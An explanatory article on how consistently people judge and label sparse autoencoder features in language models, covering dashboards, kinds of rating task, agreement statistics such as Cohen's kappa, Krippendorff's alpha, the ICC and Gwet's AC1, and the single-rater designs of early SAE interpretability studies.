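# Inter-rater reliability of human judgments about neural network features

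## What people judge when they interpret a feature

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different people give the same judgment about the same items. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long measured it, for instance by giving several doctors the same X-rays. It also applies to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. Researchers in this field look at evidence about one small part of a network and describe in words what they think it stands for. A second researcher with the same evidence may reach a different interpretation.

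### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the simplest case, each number belongs to one neuron, and the neuron "activates" or "fires" on a token when its number is above zero.

To find out what a neuron represents, people can collect the texts that activate it and look for what they share, but often the texts share nothing obvious. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts.

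A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the model's activations x and computes a much longer list of numbers f, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the W's and b's. In the basic version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large totals in f, which pushes most of its entries to zero. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual size of f as 16,384 to 262,144 entries, with typically fewer than 1% active on any one input.

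Each entry of f is a feature. More generally, a feature is any unit or direction in a network, including a single neuron, whose activation researchers take to represent something in the input. The training formula involves no words, so a feature comes out of training with an index number but no name. Someone has to write a short description of what the feature responds to or does, called its explanation or label.

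Language models now write most feature labels because there are so many features. The model that writes an explanation is called the explainer. A scorer, which may be the same model, then grades the explanation, for example by using it to guess which of a set of texts activate the feature. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps 16,384 features, using a language model to name both the features and the clusters they form.

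Features can also form circuits, sets of connected features or other components that together carry out one behaviour of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) studied how an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". It traced one path from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote names of sports, and a second path from the player's name to features about basketball. The accuracy of such an account depends on the labels given to the features. If "basketball discussion" is the wrong label for a group of features, the explanation of the second path would also have to change.

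### Reading a dashboard

A dashboard is the page of evidence that a rater sees about one feature. The public website Neuronpedia hosts many dashboards, and its *SAE Features* lists their usual contents: the texts that activate the feature most, the output words it makes more or less likely, some statistics, and often an automatic explanation. Visitors can test whether the feature fires on text they type in, vote for an explanation, or add another.

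The following dashboard is invented, with the activating word in bold.

| Part of the dashboard | Contents |
|---|---|
| Strongest activations | "Heavy rain **delayed** the final until Sunday"; "The judge **postponed** the hearing again" |
| Middling activations | "The ferry is running **late**"; "They **rescheduled** the exam" |
| Weak activations | "The band **cancelled** its tour"; "Please **wait** here"; "Bake in a **slow** oven" |
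| Promoted output words | until, indefinitely, pending, again |
| Share of tokens on which it fires | 0.02% |

Careful raters could interpret this feature differently. A rater who reads only the top row will probably write "postponement of scheduled events". The ferry does not quite fit that label, since nobody postponed it, and a rater who gives that row more weight might prefer "things that happen later than planned". The slow oven fits neither label and could be noise, the edge of a broad concept about slowness, or a second meaning. The promoted words suggest another reading, that the feature helps the model predict what follows a verb of delay.

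What people conclude from a dashboard depends partly on how much of the feature's weaker activation range it shows. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one when raters see just the strongest examples. For one of their own features, text in Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which it fired strongly, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active.

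The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. Neuronpedia puts the automatic explanation at the top left of the page, where visitors are likely to read it first. Kim and colleagues have users look for the pattern in the texts before seeing any explanation, because this helps users notice what the explainers missed.

### Five kinds of judgment

**Writing a label** is the most open of the tasks, and its results are the hardest to compare across people. "Postponement" and "events put off to a later date" mean the same thing, but "postponement" and "lateness" only overlap, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as a disagreement. Another option is to measure the difference with a model. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described 100 features of an image network from sets of generated pictures. A text-embedding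 model, which places phrases of similar meaning near each other, then measured how widely the descriptions were spread. This is quick, but the result depends on which phrases the embedding model treats as similar. It might well place "delayed" close to "cancelled", despite their different meanings. Some features are also easier to label than others. Ameisen and colleagues had the least trouble with features tied to particular input or output words, and more with the abstract ones common in a model's middle layers.

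**Accepting or rejecting a given label** gives a cleaner record because each rater answers yes or no. Kim and colleagues accept an explanation only if it matches the pattern in all the activating texts and separates them from texts that leave the feature inactive. A rater who follows this strict rule would reject "postponement of scheduled events" because of the oven. Another, who thinks a label should cover the strong activations and tolerate some noise, would accept it. These two raters may see the same pattern and differ only about how good a label has to be, so written criteria are especially important for this task.

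**Rating interpretability on a scale** means judging how clear the feature is, or how plausible its explanation is. The rubric of Bricken and colleagues adds up four scores: 0–3 for the rater's confidence, 0–5 for how well the activating tokens fit the interpretation, 0–3 for how well the promoted words fit, and 0–3 for how specific the interpretation is. Raters add one point if some promoted words do not fit but have clearly weaker effects than those that do. The maximum is 14, because a feature with a perfect score for promoted words cannot get the extra point.

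Disagreement on a scale has a size. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated the same 40 features for plausibility on a five-point scale, with 4 or more counting as a pass. A 4 against a 5 is a small difference, and both are passes. A 3 against a 4 is no larger, yet one rater has failed the feature and the other has passed it. Totals can also hide a difference. Under the 14-point rubric, a rater with full confidence in a vague reading and a rater with little confidence in a very specific one can both arrive at 8. (The usual statistics reflect these distinctions: kappa is for categories, the intraclass correlation for numerical ratings.)

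**Predicting whether the feature activates on a new input** differs from the other tasks because the network's activations determine the correct answer. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gave each of three annotators 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and two texts of similar meaning, then picked the text they thought activates the feature. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators made 450 activation predictions each. When two raters choose different texts from a pair, one of them is wrong, but the explanation may be at fault. Given only the explanation "postponement of scheduled events", two sensible people could make different guesses about whether the feature activates on "The dentist moved my appointment to May".

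**Assigning a cause of failure** is the next step when a rater finds a label inadequate. Kim and colleagues sort features into five categories, one of which is for features with good explanations. Two are for failures of the explainer, which missed either a surface pattern such as a shared word fragment ("Missed Syntax") or a shared topic or tone ("Missed Context"). The last two are for failures of the SAE, which has either split one concept arbitrarily between two features ("Incoherent Splitting") or produced a feature whose activating texts have no common pattern ("Noisy Activation"). If one rater files the invented feature under "Missed Context", because they think the real topic is slowness of every kind, and another files it under "Noisy Activation", they will disagree about whether to look for a better explanation or filter the feature out.

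Real cases can be just as hard to settle. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a feature that was automatically labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" but also fired strongly on a photographer's exposure settings. They could not tell whether the feature combines several concepts, the automatic label was wrong, or their attempt to steer the model, by artificially raising or lowering the feature and watching the output, had failed.

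### Agreement, correctness and repeatability

Raters can agree with one another (reliability) without being right about the network (validity). The coffee feature in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper is an example. Its automatic label was "references to coffee", but it fired on the letters "coff" more generally, including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Ten raters shown a dashboard full of cafés would very likely have agreed on the same wrong label.

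Even perfect agreement between raters doesn't show on its own that they are accurate. Suppose each feature has a correct answer, accept or reject, and two raters give the same answer on a share p of the features. Where they differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so poor agreement does show that mistakes are being made. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy is therefore between (1 − p)/2 and p + (1 − p)/2. At 70% agreement, that is between 15% and 85%. At 100% agreement, it can be anything from 0 to 100%.

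Whether a retrained SAE would contain the same feature is a separate question, more about the SAE than about the people judging it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values shared only 30% of their features. In a smaller model, many features that appeared in only one run still had good explanations. The amount of overlap depends heavily on the set-up. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reported an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs, where 1 would mean identical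 sets of features. Song and colleagues caution that even a highly consistent set can yield explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to the model.

### Features have no answer sheet

Many labelling jobs have a correct answer somewhere, even if it is expensive to get. SAE features have no such reference, as Kim and colleagues stress, because no human concept entered the training. A researcher can check where a feature fires, and this is what the prediction task does. But two labels such as "postponement" and "lateness" might predict the activations on ordinary text almost equally well, and the network does not settle which is the better name. Kim and colleagues borrow a remedy from qualitative research, where several people code the same interviews independently and their consensus stands in for the missing truth. (In their system the independent coders are three language models, with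 a human expert making the final judgment.)

Much of the field has relied on few raters. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgment of interpretability. In their paper, that judgment came from one blinded rater, also an author, who scored 412 slices of the activation range across 162 features and neurons. Their conclusion that features are much easier to interpret than neurons rests on those scores and two automated measures. Blinding guards against favouritism, but with only one rater, there is no way to tell whether a colleague would have given the same scores.

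Circuit research similarly depends on human readers. Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features in their graphs and then grouped related ones by hand, having found human labels generally more reliable than automated ones. Because this grouping is slow, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) proposes giving it to a language model.

There are reasons not to worry too much about imperfect labels. Ameisen and colleagues found that such labels still let them see significant structure in their graphs, and they tested their accounts by altering features and checking whether the output changed as expected. In some papers, labels also have only a minor role. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) presents them as brief anchors that help a reader through its tables, and a second rater would add little there. But an experiment only tests the readings that somebody thought of. The coffee label would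 pass any number of experiments on sentences about espresso and fail only when someone tried a sentence about a funeral. A second rater who reads the same dashboard differently can suggest such tests.

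## How agreement between raters is measured

Suppose two people each accept or reject the labels of 100 features and give the same answer for 90 of them. Some of those matches would have occurred even if neither person had looked at a dashboard, so the agreement may be weaker than it looks. Statisticians have proposed several ways to allow for this, and the results can differ widely. For the same set of judgments, one common coefficient can be 0.44 and another 0.88.

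### Percent agreement and Cohen's κ

Percent agreement, pₐ, is the number of items on which the raters gave the same answer, divided by the number of items. It works for any set of categories and is easy to understand, but raters who have few categories to choose from often match by chance. If two raters each accept 80% of labels at random, they will both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68%. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a teaching example in which two observers agree 68% of the time and do no better than chance.

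Several coefficients correct for luck with the same formula:

coefficient = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the amount by which the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance agreement.

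The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced κ in 1960 for two raters who sort items into unordered categories. It assumes that each rater uses the categories as often as they actually did, but with no connection between the two sets of answers:

pₑ = Σₖ p_Ak · p_Bk

where p_Ak is the share of items that rater A puts in category k. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, works through 100 invented subjects. Both raters choose category 1 for 35 subjects and category 2 for 40, so pₐ = 0.75. Rater A uses category 1 for 55 subjects and rater B uses it for 40, so pₑ = 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49. Then κ = (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.51. The raters achieved about half of the agreement that chance had left open.

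Cohen's κ suits accept-or-reject judgments and unordered labels, such as Kim and colleagues' five categories of explanation quality and failure. It works poorly for a five-point scale because it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5.

### Weighted κ and partial credit

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, dealt with ordered scales by allowing partial credit for near misses. In terms of penalties, the formula is:

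κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

The share of items that rater A rates i and rater B rates j is oᵢⱼ. The share expected by chance is eᵢⱼ = p_Ai · p_Bj, where p_Ai is the share of items A rates i and p_Bj is the share B rates j. The penalty wᵢⱼ is 0 for an exact match and grows with the distance between the ratings, usually as |i − j| (linear weights) or (i − j)² (quadratic weights). If every mismatch has the same penalty, weighted κ equals Cohen's original κ.

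The researcher chooses the weights, and this choice can affect the coefficient more than the raters' judgments do. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reprints the diagnoses of two neurologists who sorted patient records into certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 33 of 69 patients from New Orleans (48%). The table of their diagnoses for these patients gives the following coefficients.

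| Treatment of near misses | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| No credit (Cohen's κ) | 0.30 |
| Linear weights | 0.48 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.63 |
| Full credit for neighbouring classes | 0.79 |

The diagnoses are the same in every row. A weighted κ therefore means little unless the study also gives the weights.

### Why "within one point" flatters a scale

Giving full credit for neighbouring classes means counting ratings "within one point" of each other as agreement. For the New Orleans patients, this raises raw agreement from 48% to 93% and the agreement expected by chance from 26% to 66%, so the neurologists still did much better than chance.

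Raters may use only part of the scale when scoring features, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters use a scale from 1 to 5 but ignore the features and score at random, giving only 3, 4 and 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. They give the same score with probability 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 37.5%. They are more than one point apart only when one gives a 3 and the other a 5, which has probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 12.5%. Chance alone therefore produces 87.5% agreement within one point.

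A study that reported 90% agreement on such a scale would be only slightly above chance. The corrected value is (0.90 − 0.875) / (1 − 0.875) = 0.20. If the raters had instead spread their scores evenly over all five points, chance agreement would be 52%, and the corrected value would be 0.79. Readers can't tell these cases apart without knowing how often each rater used each score.

The tolerance also counts a 3 and a 4 as agreement, even in a study such as *From Input to Output*, where 4 is the pass mark.

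### More than two raters, and missing ratings

Joseph Fleiss extended the chance correction to larger groups in 1971. Fleiss' κ is based on the share of rater pairs that match on each item. With n items and r raters, rᵢₖ of whom put item i in category k:

pₐ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ(rᵢₖ − 1) / (r(r − 1))

pₑ = Σₖ πₖ²

where πₖ is the share of all ratings that fall in category k. If two of three raters accept a label and the third rejects it, one pair in three matches, so that feature contributes 1/3. This pairwise figure is higher than the share of unanimous verdicts. Three raters who agree unanimously on 80% of accept-or-reject judgments have a pairwise agreement of 87%, and a paper that gives only "agreement" could mean either.

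Fleiss' κ suits unordered categories when every item has the same number of ratings. It estimates chance agreement from all raters' pooled answers, whereas Cohen's κ uses how often each rater chooses each category. With two raters, Fleiss' κ therefore equals Scott's π, an older coefficient, and is slightly lower than Cohen's κ when one rater is stricter than the other.

Krippendorff's α is more flexible. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it for any number of raters, with gaps in the data, and for categories, ranks or numbers. It compares observed with expected disagreement:

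α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ = (1/n) Σ o_ck δ²_ck

Dₑ = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ n_c n_k δ²_ck

In these formulas, n is the number of ratings given to items that were rated at least twice, and n_c is the number of those ratings with the value c. o_ck counts how often c and k occur together on an item, scaled so that items with many raters do not count too heavily. For categories, the squared difference δ²_ck is 0 if c and k match and 1 otherwise. For numbers, it is (c − k)². For ranks, it depends on how many ratings lie between c and k.

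One of Krippendorff's examples has four observers and 12 items, with 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing. α is 0.743 if the ratings 1 to 5 are treated as category names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. As with weighted κ, a study has to report which version of α it used.

α's tolerance for missing ratings is useful when there are too many features for everyone to rate. A team of six could divide 300 features so that two people rate each one, and α would still use every rating. A feature with only one rating contributes nothing because there is no second rating to compare it with. For two raters, unordered categories and complete data, α differs from Scott's π only by a small-sample adjustment, which on 100 features would raise 90% agreement to 90.05%.

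### Numerical ratings and the intraclass correlation

For numerical ratings, such as totals on Bricken and colleagues' 14-point rubric, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It treats each rating as a sum of parts:

rating = overall mean + feature effect + rater effect + remainder

The feature effect is how much higher or lower a feature scores than the average feature, and the rater effect is how generous the rater is. The remainder includes mistakes and cases where a rater likes a particular feature more than other raters do. Four versions of the ICC can be calculated from V_F, V_R and V_E, the variances of these three parts.

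| | One rater | Mean of k raters |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | V_F / (V_F + V_R + V_E) | V_F / (V_F + (V_R + V_E)/k) |
| Consistency | V_F / (V_F + V_E) | V_F / (V_F + V_E/k) |

Researchers estimate the variances from a table in which k raters each score the same n features. A two-way analysis of variance gives a mean square (MS) for features, one for raters and one for error. The error variance is then V_E = MS_error, the rater variance is V_R = (MS_raters − MS_error)/n, and the feature variance is V_F = (MS_features − MS_error)/k.

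An ICC for consistency leaves out the rater effect, so it does not penalise one rater for being harsher than another. Suppose rater A gives four features the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Consistency is a perfect 1, since B is always exactly one point higher. Absolute agreement for a single rater is 0.77. Consistency is enough if the study only ranks features from clearest to least clear. It isn't enough if features have to reach a pass mark, because with a pass mark of 4, A would pass one feature and B would pass two. (The vocabulary can mislead here. Organisational researchers tend to use "reliability" for similar rankings and "agreement" for matching scores, while medical researchers often use "reliability" for matching scores.)

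Whether to report the ICC for one rater or for the mean of k raters depends on how the study uses the scores. Averaging cancels out some of the error. If V_F equals V_E and the raters are equally generous, the ICC is 0.50 for one rater and 0.80 for the mean of four. The Spearman-Brown formula gives this relation for any number of raters. A team might have four people rate a small trial set and report 0.80, but then have only one person rate each of the remaining features. The scores in the main dataset would then have a reliability of 0.50.

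The ICC also depends on which features are in the sample. Suppose V_E is 0.5 and there is no rater effect. In a varied sample with V_F = 2, the ICC is 0.80. If the researchers first remove all the unclear features and V_F drops to 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.33, even though the raters and the amount of error are the same. Landis and Koch note that κ is closely analogous to the ICC, and κ has a similar weakness.

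### The prevalence problem

Prevalence is how common each answer is among the rated items. The next table shows two samples of 100 features with the same percent agreement. In both samples, the raters disagree on ten features, and each rater accepts five that the other rejects.

| | Mostly good labels | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 45 |
| Both reject | 5 | 45 |
| Raters split | 10 | 10 |
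| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement under κ | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In the first sample, each rater accepts 90 of the 100 labels, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Observed agreement is 0.90, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the second sample, observed agreement is also 0.90, but each rater accepts 50 labels, so chance agreement is 0.50 and κ = 0.80.

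Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, regards it as a defect that Cohen's κ and Scott's π can be low even when raters agree on most items. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters both say yes to 118 of 125 people and split on the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of people, but π is −0.03, which would mean that they agreed less often than expected by chance. Gwet argues that κ and π overestimate chance agreement because they are calculated as if any rating could be a guess, when raters guess only on the items they are unsure about.

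Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the same general formula with a different chance term:

pₑ = (1/(q − 1)) Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

where q is the number of categories. With two categories, this becomes 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters accept. The reasoning is that if at least one rater is flipping a coin, the two will match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters flip coins, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the two answers, as 4π(1 − π). This is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly all the answers are the same. Half of it is 2π(1 − π). For the sample of mostly good labels, pₑ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. AC1 suits unordered categories with two or more raters, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes a weighted version, AC2, for ordered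 and numerical ratings.

Gwet's best argument is that κ can fall even when the raters' skill stays the same. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of labels correctly, whether the label is good or bad, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of labels whatever the mix of good and bad labels, but their κ is 0.81 when half the labels are good and 0.45 when 95% are. In Gwet's simulations, where 95% of people had the trait, κ fell short of the true reliability by 32% to 60% on average, and AC1 by about 2% at most.

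AC1 has become popular, with yearly citations of Gwet's paper rising from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) suggest that it might always be the right choice. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84.2%, κ was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, and Zec and colleagues considered only the AC1 value plausible.

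Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π), which AC1 uses as its estimate of chance agreement, is the probability that two independent raters with the same rate of positive ratings will disagree. AC1 therefore subtracts less as one answer becomes more common, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each rate 90% of items positive, and no item is rated negative by both. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest figure possible at those rates. Here κ is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. If the items were feature labels, AC1 would be fairly high even though the raters never judged the same label bad.

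Vach and Gerke also discount the simulations in which AC1 came closest to the "true" reliability, because Gwet defined that reliability within the same framework that produced AC1, which made this result likely.

For feature studies, Vach and Gerke have the better case. A second rater is usually there to help find the bad labels, and κ reflects how well the two raters agree on which ones those are. In the sample of mostly good labels, each rater rejects ten and they have five in common, so each confirms only half of the other's rejections, compared with 90% in the even mix. The same problem affects the two equally skilled raters in Gwet's argument. When 95% of labels are good, each rater wrongly rejects good labels amounting to 4.75% of the total and rightly rejects bad labels amounting to another 4.75%. Half of each rater's rejections are therefore mistakes, which makes them much less informative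 than before, even though the rater's skill hasn't changed.

The trial data from Zec and colleagues also fit this reading. One evaluator found no community-randomised trials, while the others found four and six. A κ near zero reasonably summarises how well the three could identify such trials together.

Still, κ is hard to compare between studies with different mixes of features, and it is unstable when one answer is rare. In Zec and colleagues' example, its confidence interval ran from −1 to 1. AC1 is steadier, although it also changes with prevalence, from 0.81 to 0.89 in the example of the equally skilled raters. Neither statistic can replace the counts of joint acceptances, joint rejections and splits, from which a reader can calculate both.

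### The Landis and Koch bands

Many papers translate κ into words using a scale from Landis and Koch. Values below 0 are "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 to 1 "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. They had no evidence that a κ of 0.61 is good enough for any purpose. The same level of agreement can also fall into different divisions, depending on the weights and the sample. The two neurologists' agreement on the New Orleans patients is "fair" without weights, "moderate" with linear weights and "substantial" with quadratic weights. For feature labels, 90% agreement is "moderate" in the sample of mostly good labels and "substantial" in the even mix.

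Later authors have also changed the scale. Zec and colleagues cite Landis and Koch for the rule that values under 0.4 indicate discordance, but on the original scale a κ of 0.35 is "fair". Others apply the bands to AC1. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 tends to be larger than κ, often much larger, so the same judgments would get a better label.

### Comparing labels written in free text

None of these coefficients can take two sentences as input, so researchers first have to turn free-text labels into matches, distances or categories.

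The most direct way to compare raters' labels is to have a person judge whether each pair means the same thing. But that person is another rater, with their own standard for how similar two labels must be. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that such standards differ. It analyses a dataset in which four annotators judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained each answer in writing. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Whether an explanation was accepted depended much more on who judged it than on who wrote it. In the paper's statistical model, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 1.08 between judges and 0.13 between writers. If a feature study used only one person to match labels, its measure of agreement would depend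 partly on how strict that person was.

Two raters can also give a feature the same label but disagree about when it fires. For the invented feature from the previous section, both might write "delay", although only one would expect it to fire on the slow oven.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* measures agreement by text similarity, so nobody has to judge whether two labels match. But a similarity score has no obvious chance level. Feature labels are all short phrases written in much the same style, so an embedding model will give even labels for unrelated features somewhat similar embeddings. A correction based on Krippendorff's ratio would divide the average distance between labels for the same feature by the average distance between labels for different features, and subtract the result from 1. Even with this correction, "words about delay" and "words about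 delay, except in sport" would probably score as similar, although they make opposite predictions about whether the feature responds to text about a postponed sports final.

Another option is to sort the labels into categories, such as time, place, grammar and emotion, and then calculate κ or α. The result depends on how coarse the categories are. If "time" is a single category, "postponement" matches "lateness", but it also matches "days of the week". Finer categories would separate "postponement" from "days of the week", but they would also create more borderline cases. The people sorting the labels can disagree, so the sorting needs its own reliability check.

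### Rater error and differences of interpretation

A coefficient counts a disagreement in the same way whether one rater was tired or the two have different views of the feature. Chew and colleagues set out a model that separates these causes. In their framework, the answer that rater i gives for item j on occasion t depends on five things:

- μⱼ, the reading of the item that raters share
- δᵢⱼ, a stable difference in how this rater interprets this item
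- βⱼ, how hard the item is for everyone
- ρᵢ, the rater's general tendency, such as strictness
- σᵢⱼₜ, a passing influence such as fatigue or distraction

All of these could affect judgments of the "postponement" feature. The slow oven makes the dashboard hard for anyone to interpret (β). A rater who thinks a label must cover every activation will reject this label and many others (ρ). Someone may skip a row by accident (σ). A rater who believes the feature is really about lateness will probably still believe it next month (δ). Landis and Koch's data show how large a general tendency can be. Of 149 patients from Winnipeg, the Winnipeg neurologist classed 84 as certain cases, and the New Orleans neurologist classed 44.

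If each rater judges each feature only once, researchers can't tell a mistake from a stable difference of interpretation. Telling them apart requires repeated judgments, so Chew and colleagues chose a dataset in which annotators revisited their own answers. For each of its 500 sentence pairs, annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither.

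Chew and colleagues analysed these data under two definitions of error. They first counted any departure from the consensus as an error. Under this definition, items differed more (standard deviation 0.74) than annotators did (0.30). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but this figure is partly circular because the ambiguity measure came from the same annotations.

The results changed when Chew and colleagues counted an error only if annotators later rejected their own answer and explanation. The standard deviation between items fell to 0.05, and the standard deviation between annotators rose to 1.19. Ambiguity was now associated with about one-third lower odds of an error. Annotators disagreed with one another about the ambiguous items but tended to stand by their own interpretations. Chew and colleagues conclude that several coherent interpretations describe this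 task better than one correct answer plus noise.

The conclusion is based on four annotators and one task, so it may not apply to features. Annotators can also stand by an answer that is wrong. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators might consistently agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training. Raters using a dashboard, for example, could share the shortcut of reading only the strongest activations.

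When hard items cause most of the disagreement, Chew and colleagues recommend clarifying the items and improving the instructions. When most of it comes from stable differences in interpretation, they recommend keeping the different answers instead of reducing them to a majority vote. For a feature, this could mean recording both "postponement" and "lateness" as labels.

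## Rating studies that report no agreement between raters

Every coefficient in the previous section requires at least two judgments of the same item. The rating studies behind the early claims that people can interpret SAE features mostly collected only one judgment per item. Such a study can still show that one kind of feature is easier to interpret than another, but it can't show how reliable the individual ratings are.

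### Four early studies

Bricken and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons on their 14-point rubric. The following year, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the basic kind of SAE with the Gated SAE, which decides whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, then tested the JumpReLU SAE, which sets a feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. Their comparison also included Gated SAEs and TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, and estimated how many of the features were interpretable.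 (Crowdworkers have also rated features in work on circuits, which a later section covers.)

| | Bricken and colleagues | Rajamanoharan and colleagues (Gated) | Rajamanoharan and colleagues (JumpReLU) | Kissane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | One author | Five for the model Pythia-2.8B, seven for Gemma-7B | Five | Two authors |
| Items | 412 slices of the activation range, from 162 features and neurons | 150 features (Pythia), 192 features (Gemma) | 405 ratings from 81 SAEs | 30 features from each of 14 SAEs |
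| Scale | 0 to 14 | Yes, Maybe, No | Yes, Maybe, No | Interpretable or not |
| Evidence shown | Texts from across the activation range; promoted words | A dashboard, with emphasis on the strongest activations | Summary information; texts from across the activation range | The 20 strongest texts, random weaker ones, promoted words, and the source tokens and attention heads behind the feature |
| Blinding | Blinded rater | Type of SAE, layer and site hidden; random order | Blinded; random order | None described |
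| Result | Median of 12 for feature slices, 0 for neurons | Gated slightly higher, but not conclusively | All three types similar | 60% to 97% interpretable, depending on the SAE |

The blinding in the Gated study had one gap. Because of a debugging problem, the raters saw the features from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew which part of the model those features came from.

A "Yes" also meant different things in different studies. In the Gated study, raters decided whether any explanation fitted the feature's behaviour, particularly its strongest activations. In the JumpReLU study, they saw examples from the feature's full range and decided whether it was mostly monosemantic (having a single meaning). Kissane and colleagues set what they called a relatively high bar, for example a clear pattern in all 20 of the texts that activated the feature most strongly and throughout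 those that activated it less. Bricken and colleagues considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8, a cut-off they called very subjective.

The percentages also depend on which features the researchers left out. Bricken and colleagues excluded 460 of the 4,096 features in their main SAE, because 168 never fired on 100 million examples and 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. Kissane and colleagues excluded features that fired less than once in 100,000 inputs. The percentages in these papers therefore cover only features that fire often enough to study.

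### How many people judged each feature

In the Gated study, the number of ratings equals the number of features, so each feature had only one rater. For Pythia, the study used two types of SAE at three sites (the outputs of two kinds of sub-layer and the main stream of activations between layers) in each of five layers, for a total of 30 SAEs. Each of the five raters judged one feature from each SAE, which gives 150 ratings, and the paper reports 150 features. For Gemma, there were 24 SAEs. Six raters judged one feature from each and the seventh judged two from each, which gives 192 ratings for 192 features.

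In the JumpReLU study, each of the five raters judged one feature from each of the 81 SAEs, but the paper does not specify whether they all judged the same feature from each SAE. They probably didn't, since the study closely followed the Gated design and treated the 405 ratings as separate samples. If they did, each feature received five ratings, and the paper does not report how well those ratings agreed.

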